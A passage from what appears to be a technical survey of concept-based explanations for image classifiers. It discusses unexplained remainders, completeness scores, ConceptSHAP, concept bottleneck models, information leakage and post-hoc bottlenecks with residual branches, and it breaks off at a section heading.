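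Even a plainly stated remainder can be misread. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives 65.9% as the proportion that Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains, but in the original paper it is the proportion left unexplained. If specialists improving on the method could get this backwards, a printed percentage alone is probably not enough to keep ordinary users from misreading it.

### What the crowd workers judged

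Zhou and colleagues tested their explanations on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw two explanations of the same classification, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heat maps, which were reduced to masks over the top 20% of pixels and could be labeled with a concept name.

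In the first experiment, both robots were the same network making the same decision, and only the method of explanation differed. Zhou and colleagues compared the new explanations with either a single heat map for the class or heat maps for individual units with names from Network Dissection, which labels a unit by its overlap with annotated concepts. They made six comparisons, each with 200 ratings from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers found the new explanations more reasonable on every network, but the sizes of the preferences appear only in a bar chart.

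The workers' comments show that they judged whether an explanation was "reasonable" by comparing it with what they knew about locker rooms, since they could not see the network. One preferred an explanation because it covered more of the items usually found in a locker room, and another marked down the rival for including things that do not belong there. By this standard, a correct report that a network used "airplane" to recognise a crosswalk would score badly. The experiment is therefore evidence that people like these explanations, but not that the explanations are accurate.

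The second experiment is more relevant to finding faults. It compared different networks using the same explanation method. One robot was always ResNet50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirror-image copy of ResNet50. Both had given the same answer for the photograph, so the workers could judge them only by their explanations. With Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the workers tended to rate ResNet50 above the three weaker networks and mostly rated it equal to its mirror image, as they should have. The result was better than with CAM, the simplest kind of class heat map, and similar to or marginally better than with Grad-CAM, a more general version of CAM.

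So a few names from one photograph helped people to recognise the better network, although a heat map without any names did almost as well. The result may also be due to the concept classifiers, which were more accurate on some networks than on others. Their mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.804 on ResNet50, 0.784 on ResNet18, 0.691 on VGG16 and 0.625 on AlexNet. The names for the weaker networks may have looked odd because the classifiers made more mistakes, in which case the workers were rating the naming as much as the network.

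Neither experiment tests the claim that showing the remainder keeps people from being misled. The published description of the interface mentions heat maps and names but no remainder, so the workers probably never saw one. A direct test would show the same names to two groups, show only one group the size of the remainder, and compare how much each group trusted classifiers with known faults.

### Whether later methods report a remainder

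*ELUDE*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, is the closest successor. It also divides an explanation into a labelled and an unlabelled part, but it measures the labelled part by how many of the network's decisions that part can reproduce. It first fits a linear model that predicts the network's chosen class from human annotations of each photograph, then adds a small number of unlabelled features to predict the decisions that the annotations miss. The linear model allows negative weights, so the absence of sky can count as evidence for an indoor scene.

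How much the labels explain depends heavily on the task. When Ramaswamy and colleagues reduced a scene classifier's output to "indoor" or "outdoor", six labels (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of its decisions. With 16 scene categories, 29 labels reproduced only 46.2%. On the same photographs, a linear model using the network's own features could reproduce at most 97.7% of the indoor/outdoor decisions and 78.0% of the 16-category ones.

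Results varied widely around the 46.2% average for the 16 categories. The labels reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" decisions and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but none for seven other categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the uneven mix of photographs may be partly responsible. An analyst who knew only the average would trust the hotel explanations too little and those for industrial sites far too much.

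Ramaswamy and colleagues also make the remainder easier to inspect. Interpretable Basis Decomposition leaves one residual direction per class, with no indication of what it contains. *ELUDE* compresses the unlabelled part for all 16 categories into eight features, which raises the share of reproduced decisions to over 75%. People can look at the photographs that activate each feature most and least. In a version with four features, one responded most to castle-like buildings, a concept that a person could name and add to the vocabulary. Showing the remainder this way is more useful than reporting only its size.

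Recent methods for images have mostly not followed either example. Akash and colleagues print a percentage beside each named concept, but they divide each concept's contribution by the total for the named concepts, so the percentages add up to 100% however much the names leave out. Their tests over whole datasets, whose results a reader of a single explanation does not see, show that the names do leave something out. On ImageNet, removing their named concepts damages the classifier's performance less than removing the concepts of FACE, a rival method that can also use directions nobody can name (0.902 against 0.939, where higher means more damage). Akash and colleagues accept this lower score in exchange for having names. On retinal photographs, their method scores higher than FACE (0.954 against 0.863).

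*CE-FAM* (2025) examines one mistake, a photograph of an indigo bunting that ResNet50 classified as a goldfinch, and lists the named concepts with the largest contributions in either direction. It acknowledges that no ground truth exists for concept contributions, so it evaluates them only by inspection. The remainder has no ground truth either, so an analyst who sees a remainder of 40% has no correct value to compare it with.

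Different methods can also divide up the same score differently. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue that every concept needs two directions, one for detecting whether it is present and one for predicting how the output changes when there is more or less of it. They calculate a concept's contribution by multiplying what the first direction detects by how strongly the class responds to the second. Zhou and colleagues use a single direction per concept. Even with identical names, the two methods could leave different remainders for the same photograph, so a percentage means little unless the method is also stated.

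The most explicit accounting of the remainder comes from outside image classification. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a language model built so that the score of each piece of text it produces splits exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The unknown concepts are separate, unlabeled factors that the model has learned, and the residual is what neither kind of concept explains. Zhou and colleagues combine the unknown concepts and the residual into one number. If an image classifier reported them separately, an analyst could tell whether the explanation needs more names or better concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' classifier already computes each class score as a sum of concept contributions, so it would need only a record of which concepts have names.

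### Raising a doubt and clearing a prediction

A list of sensible names that leaves 40% unexplained can't show that a prediction is sound, since the list may omit a bad reason. This can happen because the vocabulary has no word for that reason. Broden includes colours and materials, but Zhou and colleagues used only objects and parts. If a classifier relied on a blue tint or on the blur of a particular camera, none of the 660 concepts would describe it. The evidence would go into the residual or, worse, add to the score of a concept that resembles it. The absence of a suspicious name is therefore evidence against a fault only if the method would probably have named that fault. Annotators who name concepts freely are less restricted, since one who notices a watermark can type "watermark".

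A small remainder can contain large unnamed contributions that cancel each other out. Suppose sensible named concepts contribute 9.5 to a mallard score of 10.0, leaving a residual of 0.5. That residual could consist of 4.5 from the water behind the duck and −4.0 from something else the vocabulary does not cover. Water would then contribute almost half as much as all the named concepts together, but the explanation would report a gap of only 5%. Showing the positive and negative parts separately would help, but a single residual direction does not distinguish them. It would first have to be split into smaller features, and contributions can cancel within those too.

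The unlabelled features in *ELUDE* are a step toward showing the remainder, but Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against citing the small number of these features as proof that a model is interpretable enough. Adding just eight features raised the share of the classifier's decisions that were reproduced from 46.2% to over 75%, so a great many decisions depended on them.

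## The view that the concepts must account for the whole decision

If a few unlabelled features can determine so many decisions, it seems reasonable to distrust any list of concepts until someone shows that it accounts for what the classifier does. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduces a score for how fully a list does this.

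### How a true list can omit what mattered

Yeh and colleagues mainly criticized TCAV, a common way to test whether a concept matters to a class. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes. TCAV then finds the direction in the network's activations (the numbers a layer computes from an image) that separates the examples from other images. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. People who choose which concepts to test may also just confirm what they already believed.

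In an extreme case, an explanation that correctly names nine of the ten relevant concepts can explain nothing about the output. Suppose a model receives ten coin flips and outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows only nine of the flips can do no better than guess the output, because the tenth is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even. The last layer of an image classifier adds up separate contributions, so omitting one seldom matters this much there, but earlier layers can combine features in more complicated ways.

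Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, raise a related worry about piecing concepts together from heat maps of single images, as the annotators in the bird study did. They consider this prone to confirmation bias and see no assurance that the concepts people imagine match the model's reasoning.

### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues ask how accurate a classifier would remain if it received only the concepts. They split the network into a first part, φ, which turns an image *x* into activations, and a second part, *h*, which turns the activations into a probability for each class. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. The concept scores, *v(x)*, measure how closely each region of the image matches each concept, with weak matches set to zero. A separate function, *g*, converts the scores back into activations, which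 *h* then uses to classify the image.

The completeness score, η, compares this version with the original:

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r)

Here a_f is the accuracy of the full classifier, *h(φ(x))*, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The term a_c is the highest accuracy that *h(g(v(x)))* can reach with any choice of *g*. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train *g* as a small network with 500 hidden units and leave *h* unchanged.

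Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 0.90, the accuracy recovered from the concepts is 0.75, and the chance level is 0.01, as it would be with 100 equally common classes. Then:

η = (0.75 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.74 / 0.89 = 0.83

The concepts preserve 83% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. If there were only two classes, chance accuracy would be 0.50 and the same two accuracies would give a score of 0.63.

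The score of 0.83 compares how often the two versions match the correct labels, not how often they match each other, so it isn't the share of decisions that the concepts explain. Out of 100 images, the original gets 90 right and the concept version gets 75 right. They agree on between 65 and 85 images, depending on whether they make their mistakes on the same ones. Even a score of 1 would guarantee agreement on only 80 images.

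In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) replace the correct labels with the classifier's own outputs because, they argue, whether a borrower repaid a loan is irrelevant to how the borrower's profession influenced the model. Choosing outputs over labels can make a noticeable difference. *GCExplainer* (2021), a method for networks that process graphs, lists a completeness of 0.967 for one dataset next to a model accuracy of 0.899. If both figures are accuracies on the same data, as the comparison suggests, the concepts disagree with the network on at least 6.8% of the cases they are supposed to explain.

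### Finding a complete set and sharing the credit

Yeh and colleagues also developed a method for finding concepts with a high score. It trains the concept directions and *g* together so that the classifier recovers as many correct labels as possible. Concepts found this way might still be unrecognisable, so the training objective has two more terms. One rewards a concept for being close to the image patches that match it best, and the other penalises concepts for resembling each other. People name the concepts afterwards, as with other automatic methods.

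Vielhaben and colleagues warn that pushing an explanation towards what people can interpret may make a model look more interpretable than it is. The accuracy requirement gives some protection against this, since neat concepts that miss what the classifier uses would usually recover fewer labels.

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The rule averages how much a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set:

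sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S and i) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that lacks concept *i*, |S| is the number of concepts in the group, and *m* is the total number of concepts. Suppose "wing" alone has a completeness of 0.60, "beak" alone has 0.40, and the two together have 0.83. "Wing" adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.43 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.515. "Beak" adds 0.40 or 0.23, so its share is 0.315, and the two shares add up to 0.83. If the model depends on two coin flips as described above, each flip gets a share of 0.5, although neither is useful alone.

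### What the experiments found

The best evidence for requiring completeness comes from artificial images, because Yeh and colleagues knew which concepts affected the labels. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and only five kinds affected the labels. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten best-matching patches for each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two of five methods, so every method had eight judges.

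| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based discovery | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA (directions of greatest variation) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means (clusters of similar patches) | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, using patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, using irregular image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

ACE clusters pieces of images and keeps the clusters with high TCAV scores. Students who judged its concepts mostly agreed on what they saw, but ACE missed two of the five relevant shapes. People can therefore agree on what to call the concepts even when an important one is missing.

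However, the test made naming easy, because every relevant concept was a simple shape and the students had to pick one of 15 answers. In a later study, *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), participants could answer "None of them" when they saw no consistent pattern.

Yeh and colleagues used real photographs of 50 kinds of animals and a classifier with 90% accuracy. They searched for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Completeness apparently stayed above 0.9 over a range of training settings. One concept responds to grass and matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, a background cue an analyst would want to know about. But no participants named the animal concepts, and the published examples show only concepts whose patches match closely. A concept with mixed-looking patches could be important to a class and still be missing from them.

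A ConceptSHAP value describes how much a concept helps to recover labels across the dataset, so it can't replace a measure of the concept's contribution to one prediction. In a test with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Adding phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept has the larger ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept misses.

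### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Kůr and colleagues compare the concepts with the classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels. They study methods that compress activations into concept values and use a decoder to rebuild the activations from those values. They define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over images:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations.
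- The fidelity error is the difference between the original outputs and the outputs that the rest of the network produces from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error is the smallest error that any function could achieve in recovering the original outputs from the concept values.

They prove that:

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one way to recover the outputs, and the best way cannot be worse. In the second, *L* is an upper limit on how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. If *L* is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the fidelity error is at most 1.0.

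If the reconstruction error is small and *L* is modest, the second inequality implies that the rebuilt activations give nearly the same outputs on average. If the fidelity error is small, the first inequality implies that the concept values contain nearly all the information needed to recover the outputs. A large reconstruction error doesn't show that the outputs differ much, because the changes in the activations may not affect the classifier's outputs. Nor does a large fidelity error show that the concept values lack the needed information, since another function might recover what the decoder lost.

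Kůr and colleagues used ResNet-50 and five ways of finding concepts to test the bounds. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. Relying on the limit alone would therefore lead to rejecting many adequate sets of concepts. The best alternative functions they could train reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so a large fidelity error in these tests probably meant that the concepts had lost information.

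If the decoder and the rest of the network together are affine, meaning they only compute weighted sums and add constants, then a fixed baseline plus the concepts' contributions to a single class score exactly equals the reconstructed score. Each concept's contribution is the same whether the analyst measures it by adding the concept alone, by removing it from the full set, or by multiplying its value by the score's sensitivity to it.

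The analyst may conclude that the list accounts for the whole reconstructed score, but the original score can be quite different. In the tests with affine decoders, the contributions matched the reconstructed score to within 0.00002, but the reconstructed score typically differed from the original by about 6 points. The tests used at most 50 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a large gap is not surprising. With a nonlinear decoder, the contributions could differ even from the reconstructed score, by as much as 4.5 points.

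### A whole dataset and a single image

Completeness describes how well a set of concepts works across a dataset, while coverage describes which parts of one image's explanation have names. A set of concepts can have a high completeness score and still fail completely on a few images. Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy and a chance level of 1% recognises one image in a hundred only by a watermark. If the concepts capture everything except watermarks, the recovered accuracy is 0.89 and the completeness score is 0.88 / 0.89, or 0.99. The explanation for each of those images would still omit the watermark, which is the only feature the classifier used to recognise it.

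Feng and colleagues show for a simple case that the main term of the score is an average over images with and without a concept. If a classifier answers "zebra" for 90% of striped images and "not a zebra" for 70% of the others, someone who knows only whether an image has stripes can predict the classifier's answer 90% of the time when it does and 70% of the time when it doesn't. When half the images have stripes, the average is 80%, which is too low for the striped images and too high for the others.

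Vielhaben and colleagues calculate separate figures for the class and the image. For one image, they split the class score into concept contributions and an explicit remainder, much as Zhou and colleagues did. For the class, they measure how much of its weight list, *w*, the concepts cover:

class completeness = 1 − |r|² / |w|²

Here *r* is the part of the weights outside all the concepts, and the bars stand for length. In the earlier example with "sofa" and "wall", the weights were (3, 2, 2) and the residual was (0, 0, 2), so the class completeness is 1 − 4/17, or 76%. Yet the residual supplied 8% of the score for one image and 67% for the other.

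Concepts can also contribute more than the whole score. Vielhaben and colleagues explain a photograph of a police van with enough concepts to reach a class completeness of 50%. These concepts seem to correspond to things like windows, livery, blue lights and tyres. The remainder, which the concepts don't cover, lowers the score for this photograph, so the concepts supply more than 100% of the score before the bias is added.

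The bird study's five features would probably have passed a completeness test, even though most annotators left more than half the photographs without complete names.

### Information that the names do not convey

The recovery function *g* can use any information in the concept scores, including information unrelated to a concept's name. Suppose a direction named "wing" responds strongly to wings and slightly to water. A reader learns only about wings from the name, but *g* can use small differences in the scores to detect water, which raises the completeness score. *g* also receives many more scores than there are concept names. In Yeh and colleagues' VGG16 example, the network divides the picture into 49 overlapping regions, so five concepts would provide 245 scores per image.

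Yeh and colleagues keep *h* fixed so that the score depends on the model they are explaining. This safeguard can fail, because a flexible enough *g* could determine the class on its own and then produce activations that *h* assigns to that class.

In their 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even a random direction carries information about the label. They add that concepts may never be fully complete once researchers remove misleading correlations from them. The completeness score can therefore fall when a concept is changed to match its name better.

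In text classification, *CEBaB* (2022) reports that four human-named concepts, "food", "service", "ambiance" and "noise", have a completeness above 0.9 for every model it scores with the same kind of recovery network. These topics may determine how the models rate a restaurant review, but the four directions may also carry the review's general tone, in which case "noise" could help to predict the rating of a review that never mentions noise. Scoring four random directions in the same way would show how much of the 0.9 is due to the named concepts.

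Correlations in the dataset cause a similar problem even when every name is accurate. If all the ducks in a dataset are on water and nothing else is, "beak" may be enough to predict the output of a classifier that responds only to water. Testing the classifier on photographs of ducks on land would show that it doesn't use beaks.

### Complete sets that nobody can name

PCA is the clearest example of how concepts can be complete without being meaningful to people. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, its directions maximise a score closely related to the completeness score. PCA selects directions that preserve as much variation as possible, and Yeh and colleagues consider their lack of human interpretability a major drawback.

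Concept sets with similar completeness can also differ greatly in how easy they are to name. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* reports a completeness of 0.662 for ACE and 0.630 for k-means on artificial images with five concepts. Purity, which measures how consistently a concept picks out one shape, is 0.274 for ACE and 0.724 for k-means. An analyst who chose by completeness alone would choose ACE and get concepts that mix several shapes.

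The film-review concepts raise the same difficulty despite their score of 0.97. The third has a ConceptSHAP value of 0.174, and its most frequent words include "movies", "like" and "see". Yeh and colleagues say it seems to discuss the plot without direct praise or criticism, a description that would be hard to shorten to a reliable name. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) call completeness crucial but find that the explanations from Vielhaben and colleagues' method can be hard to understand. Adding concepts until the score is high enough may make this worse, since people can use only a limited number of concepts.

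### Whether completeness is at least necessary

Defenders of completeness can accept these objections and reply that completeness is necessary but not sufficient. Yeh and colleagues never treat a high score as enough, so their method also rewards recognisable patches. They suggest that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. A low score is also useful. In the 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues advise users to label more concepts when the score is too low, and *GCExplainer* takes a score of 0.713 as a sign that its method has not yet found all the concepts.

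The reply is right if the claim is that a list of concepts contains everything a classifier generally relies on. A low completeness score, measured with a well-trained recovery function, is good evidence against that claim. But a single accurately named feature can be enough to show that the classifier used water as evidence for "mallard" in one photograph, even if the whole set has a completeness of 0.3. To claim that nothing else mattered in that photograph, an analyst needs the concepts' contributions and the remainder for that image, whatever the score for the dataset.

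The completeness score would be more useful to people who rely on the concepts' names if researchers also calculated it for the named concepts alone. This should take little extra work, because ConceptSHAP already uses the completeness of smaller groups of concepts. Suppose the full set scores 0.83 and the named concepts score 0.55. Naming the remaining concepts could then add up to 0.28, while finding missing concepts could add up to 0.17, so naming is the more promising next step. If the named concepts score 0.80 instead, naming the rest could add only 0.03, and the analyst should look for concepts that the method has missed.

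## The view that the classifier should be built on named concepts

People who name a network's features after training it have to deal with some that nobody has a word for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead choose the named concepts first, train a network to predict them from the image, and let only those predictions determine the class. Every part of the class score except the bias then comes from a named concept, so there is no unnamed remainder.

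### Three concepts and a duck

Koh and colleagues adapt an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. Training penalises wrong concept predictions as well as wrong class predictions, so the training images need labels for both, but new images don't need any labels.

Suppose a small bottleneck model uses three concepts to distinguish male mallards from male northern shovelers: a green head, which both ducks have; a yellow bill, which only the mallard has; and a white breast, which only the shoveler has. In one photograph of a mallard, the bill is in shadow and glare makes the breast look pale.

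| Concept | Predicted strength | Mallard weight | Shoveler weight | Adds to mallard | Adds to shoveler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green head" | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| "yellow bill" | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| "white breast" | 0.6 | −2 | 3 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The model picks the shoveler. A person who looks at the photograph can see that the breast is brown and change "white breast" from 0.6 to 0. The mallard score then rises to 2.4 and the shoveler score falls to 1.4, so the model picks the mallard. This doesn't require retraining the model, and the person only has to recognise a white breast and doesn't need to know which duck has one.

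In a bottleneck model, a user can change one named concept to test whether it affects the class. Koh and colleagues consider this the main advantage over naming features afterwards. Even if someone finds a direction for "white breast" in an ordinary network, it is unclear how to change that concept alone. The bottleneck models also got fewer concept labels wrong on bird images, 3% compared with about 9% for simple classifiers that read the concepts from a standard network.

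The bottleneck model lost little accuracy. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the standard network reached 82.5%, while the bottleneck model reached 80.1% when its two halves trained together and about 76% when they trained separately. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, a bottleneck model with ten concepts did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error to about 0.3.

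### Scores that carry more than their names

The class predictor, like the recovery function behind the completeness score, can use information that a concept's name does not convey. Researchers call this leakage. For example, the predictor could tell the two ducks apart if the "green head" score were usually 0.95 for mallards and 0.85 for shovelers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information about either other concepts or the class.

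Some of Koh and colleagues' own models could allow a lot of leakage. Kůr and colleagues point out that the versions that learn from predicted concepts pass on raw scores that have not yet been converted into probabilities. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.999 both amount to a confident yes, but the corresponding raw scores are 3.5 and 6.9.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this matters on the same 200 bird species. They first trained classifiers on the human annotations alone, which were one person's yes-or-no answers for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. If bottleneck models used only what the concept names express, their accuracy should be near that.

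The researchers then trained two bottleneck models on the same annotations, a standard one and a concept embedding model. The concept embedding model displays one score per concept but passes a list of numbers per concept to the class predictor. For each model, they checked how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the displayed scores.

| Source of the species prediction | Standard bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
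|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Displayed concept scores | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| The same scores, rounded to yes or no | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Internal lists of numbers | not applicable | 68.6% |

The displayed scores account for all but 15 points of the embedding model's accuracy. The other 15 points come from the model's internal lists, which contain unnamed information even though every concept in the model is named.

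The standard model uses little beyond its displayed scores, but those scores contain far more information about the species than the human annotations do. Some of this extra information may not be a problem, because the annotators made mistakes and a network that has learned from thousands of their answers could be more consistent than any one of them. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point rather than a ceiling.

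The usual way of labelling this dataset makes the problem worse. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph that shows only its head. All photographs of a species therefore share a list of concepts unique to that species. A network can recognise the species by any means and then infer the concepts from it.

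Saralajew and colleagues found that the shared labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, or 84% when counting only annotations the annotators were sure of. Koh and colleagues' models matched the shared labels about 97% of the time, which suggests they often predicted concepts the photograph did not show.

### Finding the source of the leak

To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. When a score could use the whole bird and its background, a simple classifier recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when the scores were limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 16% with the smallest patches, 9 by 9 pixels. Most of the species information had therefore come from outside the small area where a person would look for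 a curved beak. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so the drop may have other causes.

Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% with the 33-pixel patches and to 76.2% with the smallest patches, which are too small to show a shape or pattern. Training the two halves together raised the 33-pixel version's recoverable species accuracy from 43% to 55%. But it cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, because training for species accuracy changed what the concept scores meant.

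Small patches don't guarantee that a score depends on the right part of the bird. With the shared labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. The head identifies the species so well that the network used it to predict concepts for the body, wings and tail. Labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%.

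The embedding model did worse in a different test, where its concept scores barely changed when the evidence for them was removed. Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard bottlenecks as an improvised limit on how much information gets through. The class predictor can no longer use the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.85, but 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species. With the shared labels, rounding the standard model's scores reduced the recoverable accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

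*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. The score is 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents uncertainty about each concept. A fourth design, ECBM, scores only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts determine the class. The figures come from a single training run.

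### When the list is too short

A strict bottleneck model cannot use evidence that is missing from its list of concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) measured how much accuracy this loses and proposed a remedy. They keep a trained network and replace only its last step. For each concept, they use 50 pairs of example images to find a direction in the network's features. An image's score for that concept is how far its features lie along the direction, and a weighted sum of the concept scores determines the class.

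If the concepts alone are not accurate enough, the researchers add a residual branch, a second weighted sum that uses the network's original features directly:

class score = part from the named concepts + part from the original features

They train this branch after fixing the concept part, so it learns to supply whatever the concepts miss.

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
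|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects in scenes) | average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | area under the curve | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin lesions, new source) | area under the curve | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

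Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the concepts-only version as comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That description is generous for CIFAR-10 and the second set of skin lesions. Adding the residual brings all six results to within about 0.02 of the original.

On CIFAR-100, the residual raises accuracy from 52% to 68%, so the model must have misclassified at least 16% of the photographs with the concepts alone and classified them correctly with the residual. For these photographs, a list of only the concepts would explain an answer that the model did not give. Yet the user sees the same concept weights with or without the residual.

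This is the same split into a named part and a remainder that Zhou and colleagues made for already trained networks. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) states that the residual keeps the original performance but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck. The model already computes both parts, so their sizes would be easy to show for every image.

The residual can also weaken corrections to the model. In one test, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog. Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted "dog" from the evidence for "table" and rescaled the remaining weights. Over ten such tests, accuracy on photographs without the misleading cue rose by 9.3 points for the concepts-only model but by 5.8 points for the model with a residual, whose residual may still have contained information about that cue. Even without a residual, the remaining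 concepts can carry some of the information in a deleted one, so in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) retrain the model after removing a concept.

The other way to recover accuracy is to use more concepts. On CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their 170 concepts with 527 phrases from a public database of everyday knowledge. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to turn the phrases into directions. Accuracy without the residual rose from 52% to 60%.

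Using more directions can improve accuracy even if their names are meaningless, so a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the vocabulary is better. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that a model can reach high accuracy with randomly generated "concepts", because a flexible enough class predictor can undo the random mixing. For example, if two features x₁ and x₂ become the arbitrary concepts x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, adding the two and halving the result gives back x₁. A fair test therefore compares 527 named concepts with 527 random ones.

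### Correcting some concepts and not others

A person who corrects a concept assumes that the model will use the new value as its name suggests. Leakage undermines that assumption. If the "curved beak" score has been tracking the species as a whole, the class predictor has learned to treat it as evidence about the species, and a correction based on the beak alone may have an unintended effect. Koh and colleagues saw an early sign of this problem in a knee model trained with too little weight on the concepts, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

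Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage does not have to be harmful. In his view, a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some unnamed information to be accurate. He considers this harmless if the model keeps the information that the concepts lack and if information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that these conditions are not enough. Even when the second holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes, replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one can make the class prediction worse. A class predictor learns which named and unnamed values occur together, including when a concept prediction is wrong. Correcting the named value leaves the unnamed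 ones unchanged, which may produce a combination that never occurred in training.

Their experiments used bird models with 50 named concepts and a set of unnamed values. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made the average prediction worse. Training the models to do well after a full correction solved that problem, but people seldom correct 50 concepts. When the researchers corrected the concepts one at a time in random order, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91.2% of the sequences. The harm would probably be greater with shorter or less informative lists, since it increased when the named concepts left more of the species unexplained.

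Verghese and colleagues then added a training penalty for every correction that makes the prediction worse. The share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The share of harmful sequences overstates the problem, because a sequence counts as harmful however slight the damage. The largest increase in prediction error along a sequence fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. By comparison, a full correction had increased the error by 0.0198 under ordinary training. But these are averages over all the birds in the test, and a correction could still ruin the prediction for a particular bird.

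### Concepts that a language model proposes

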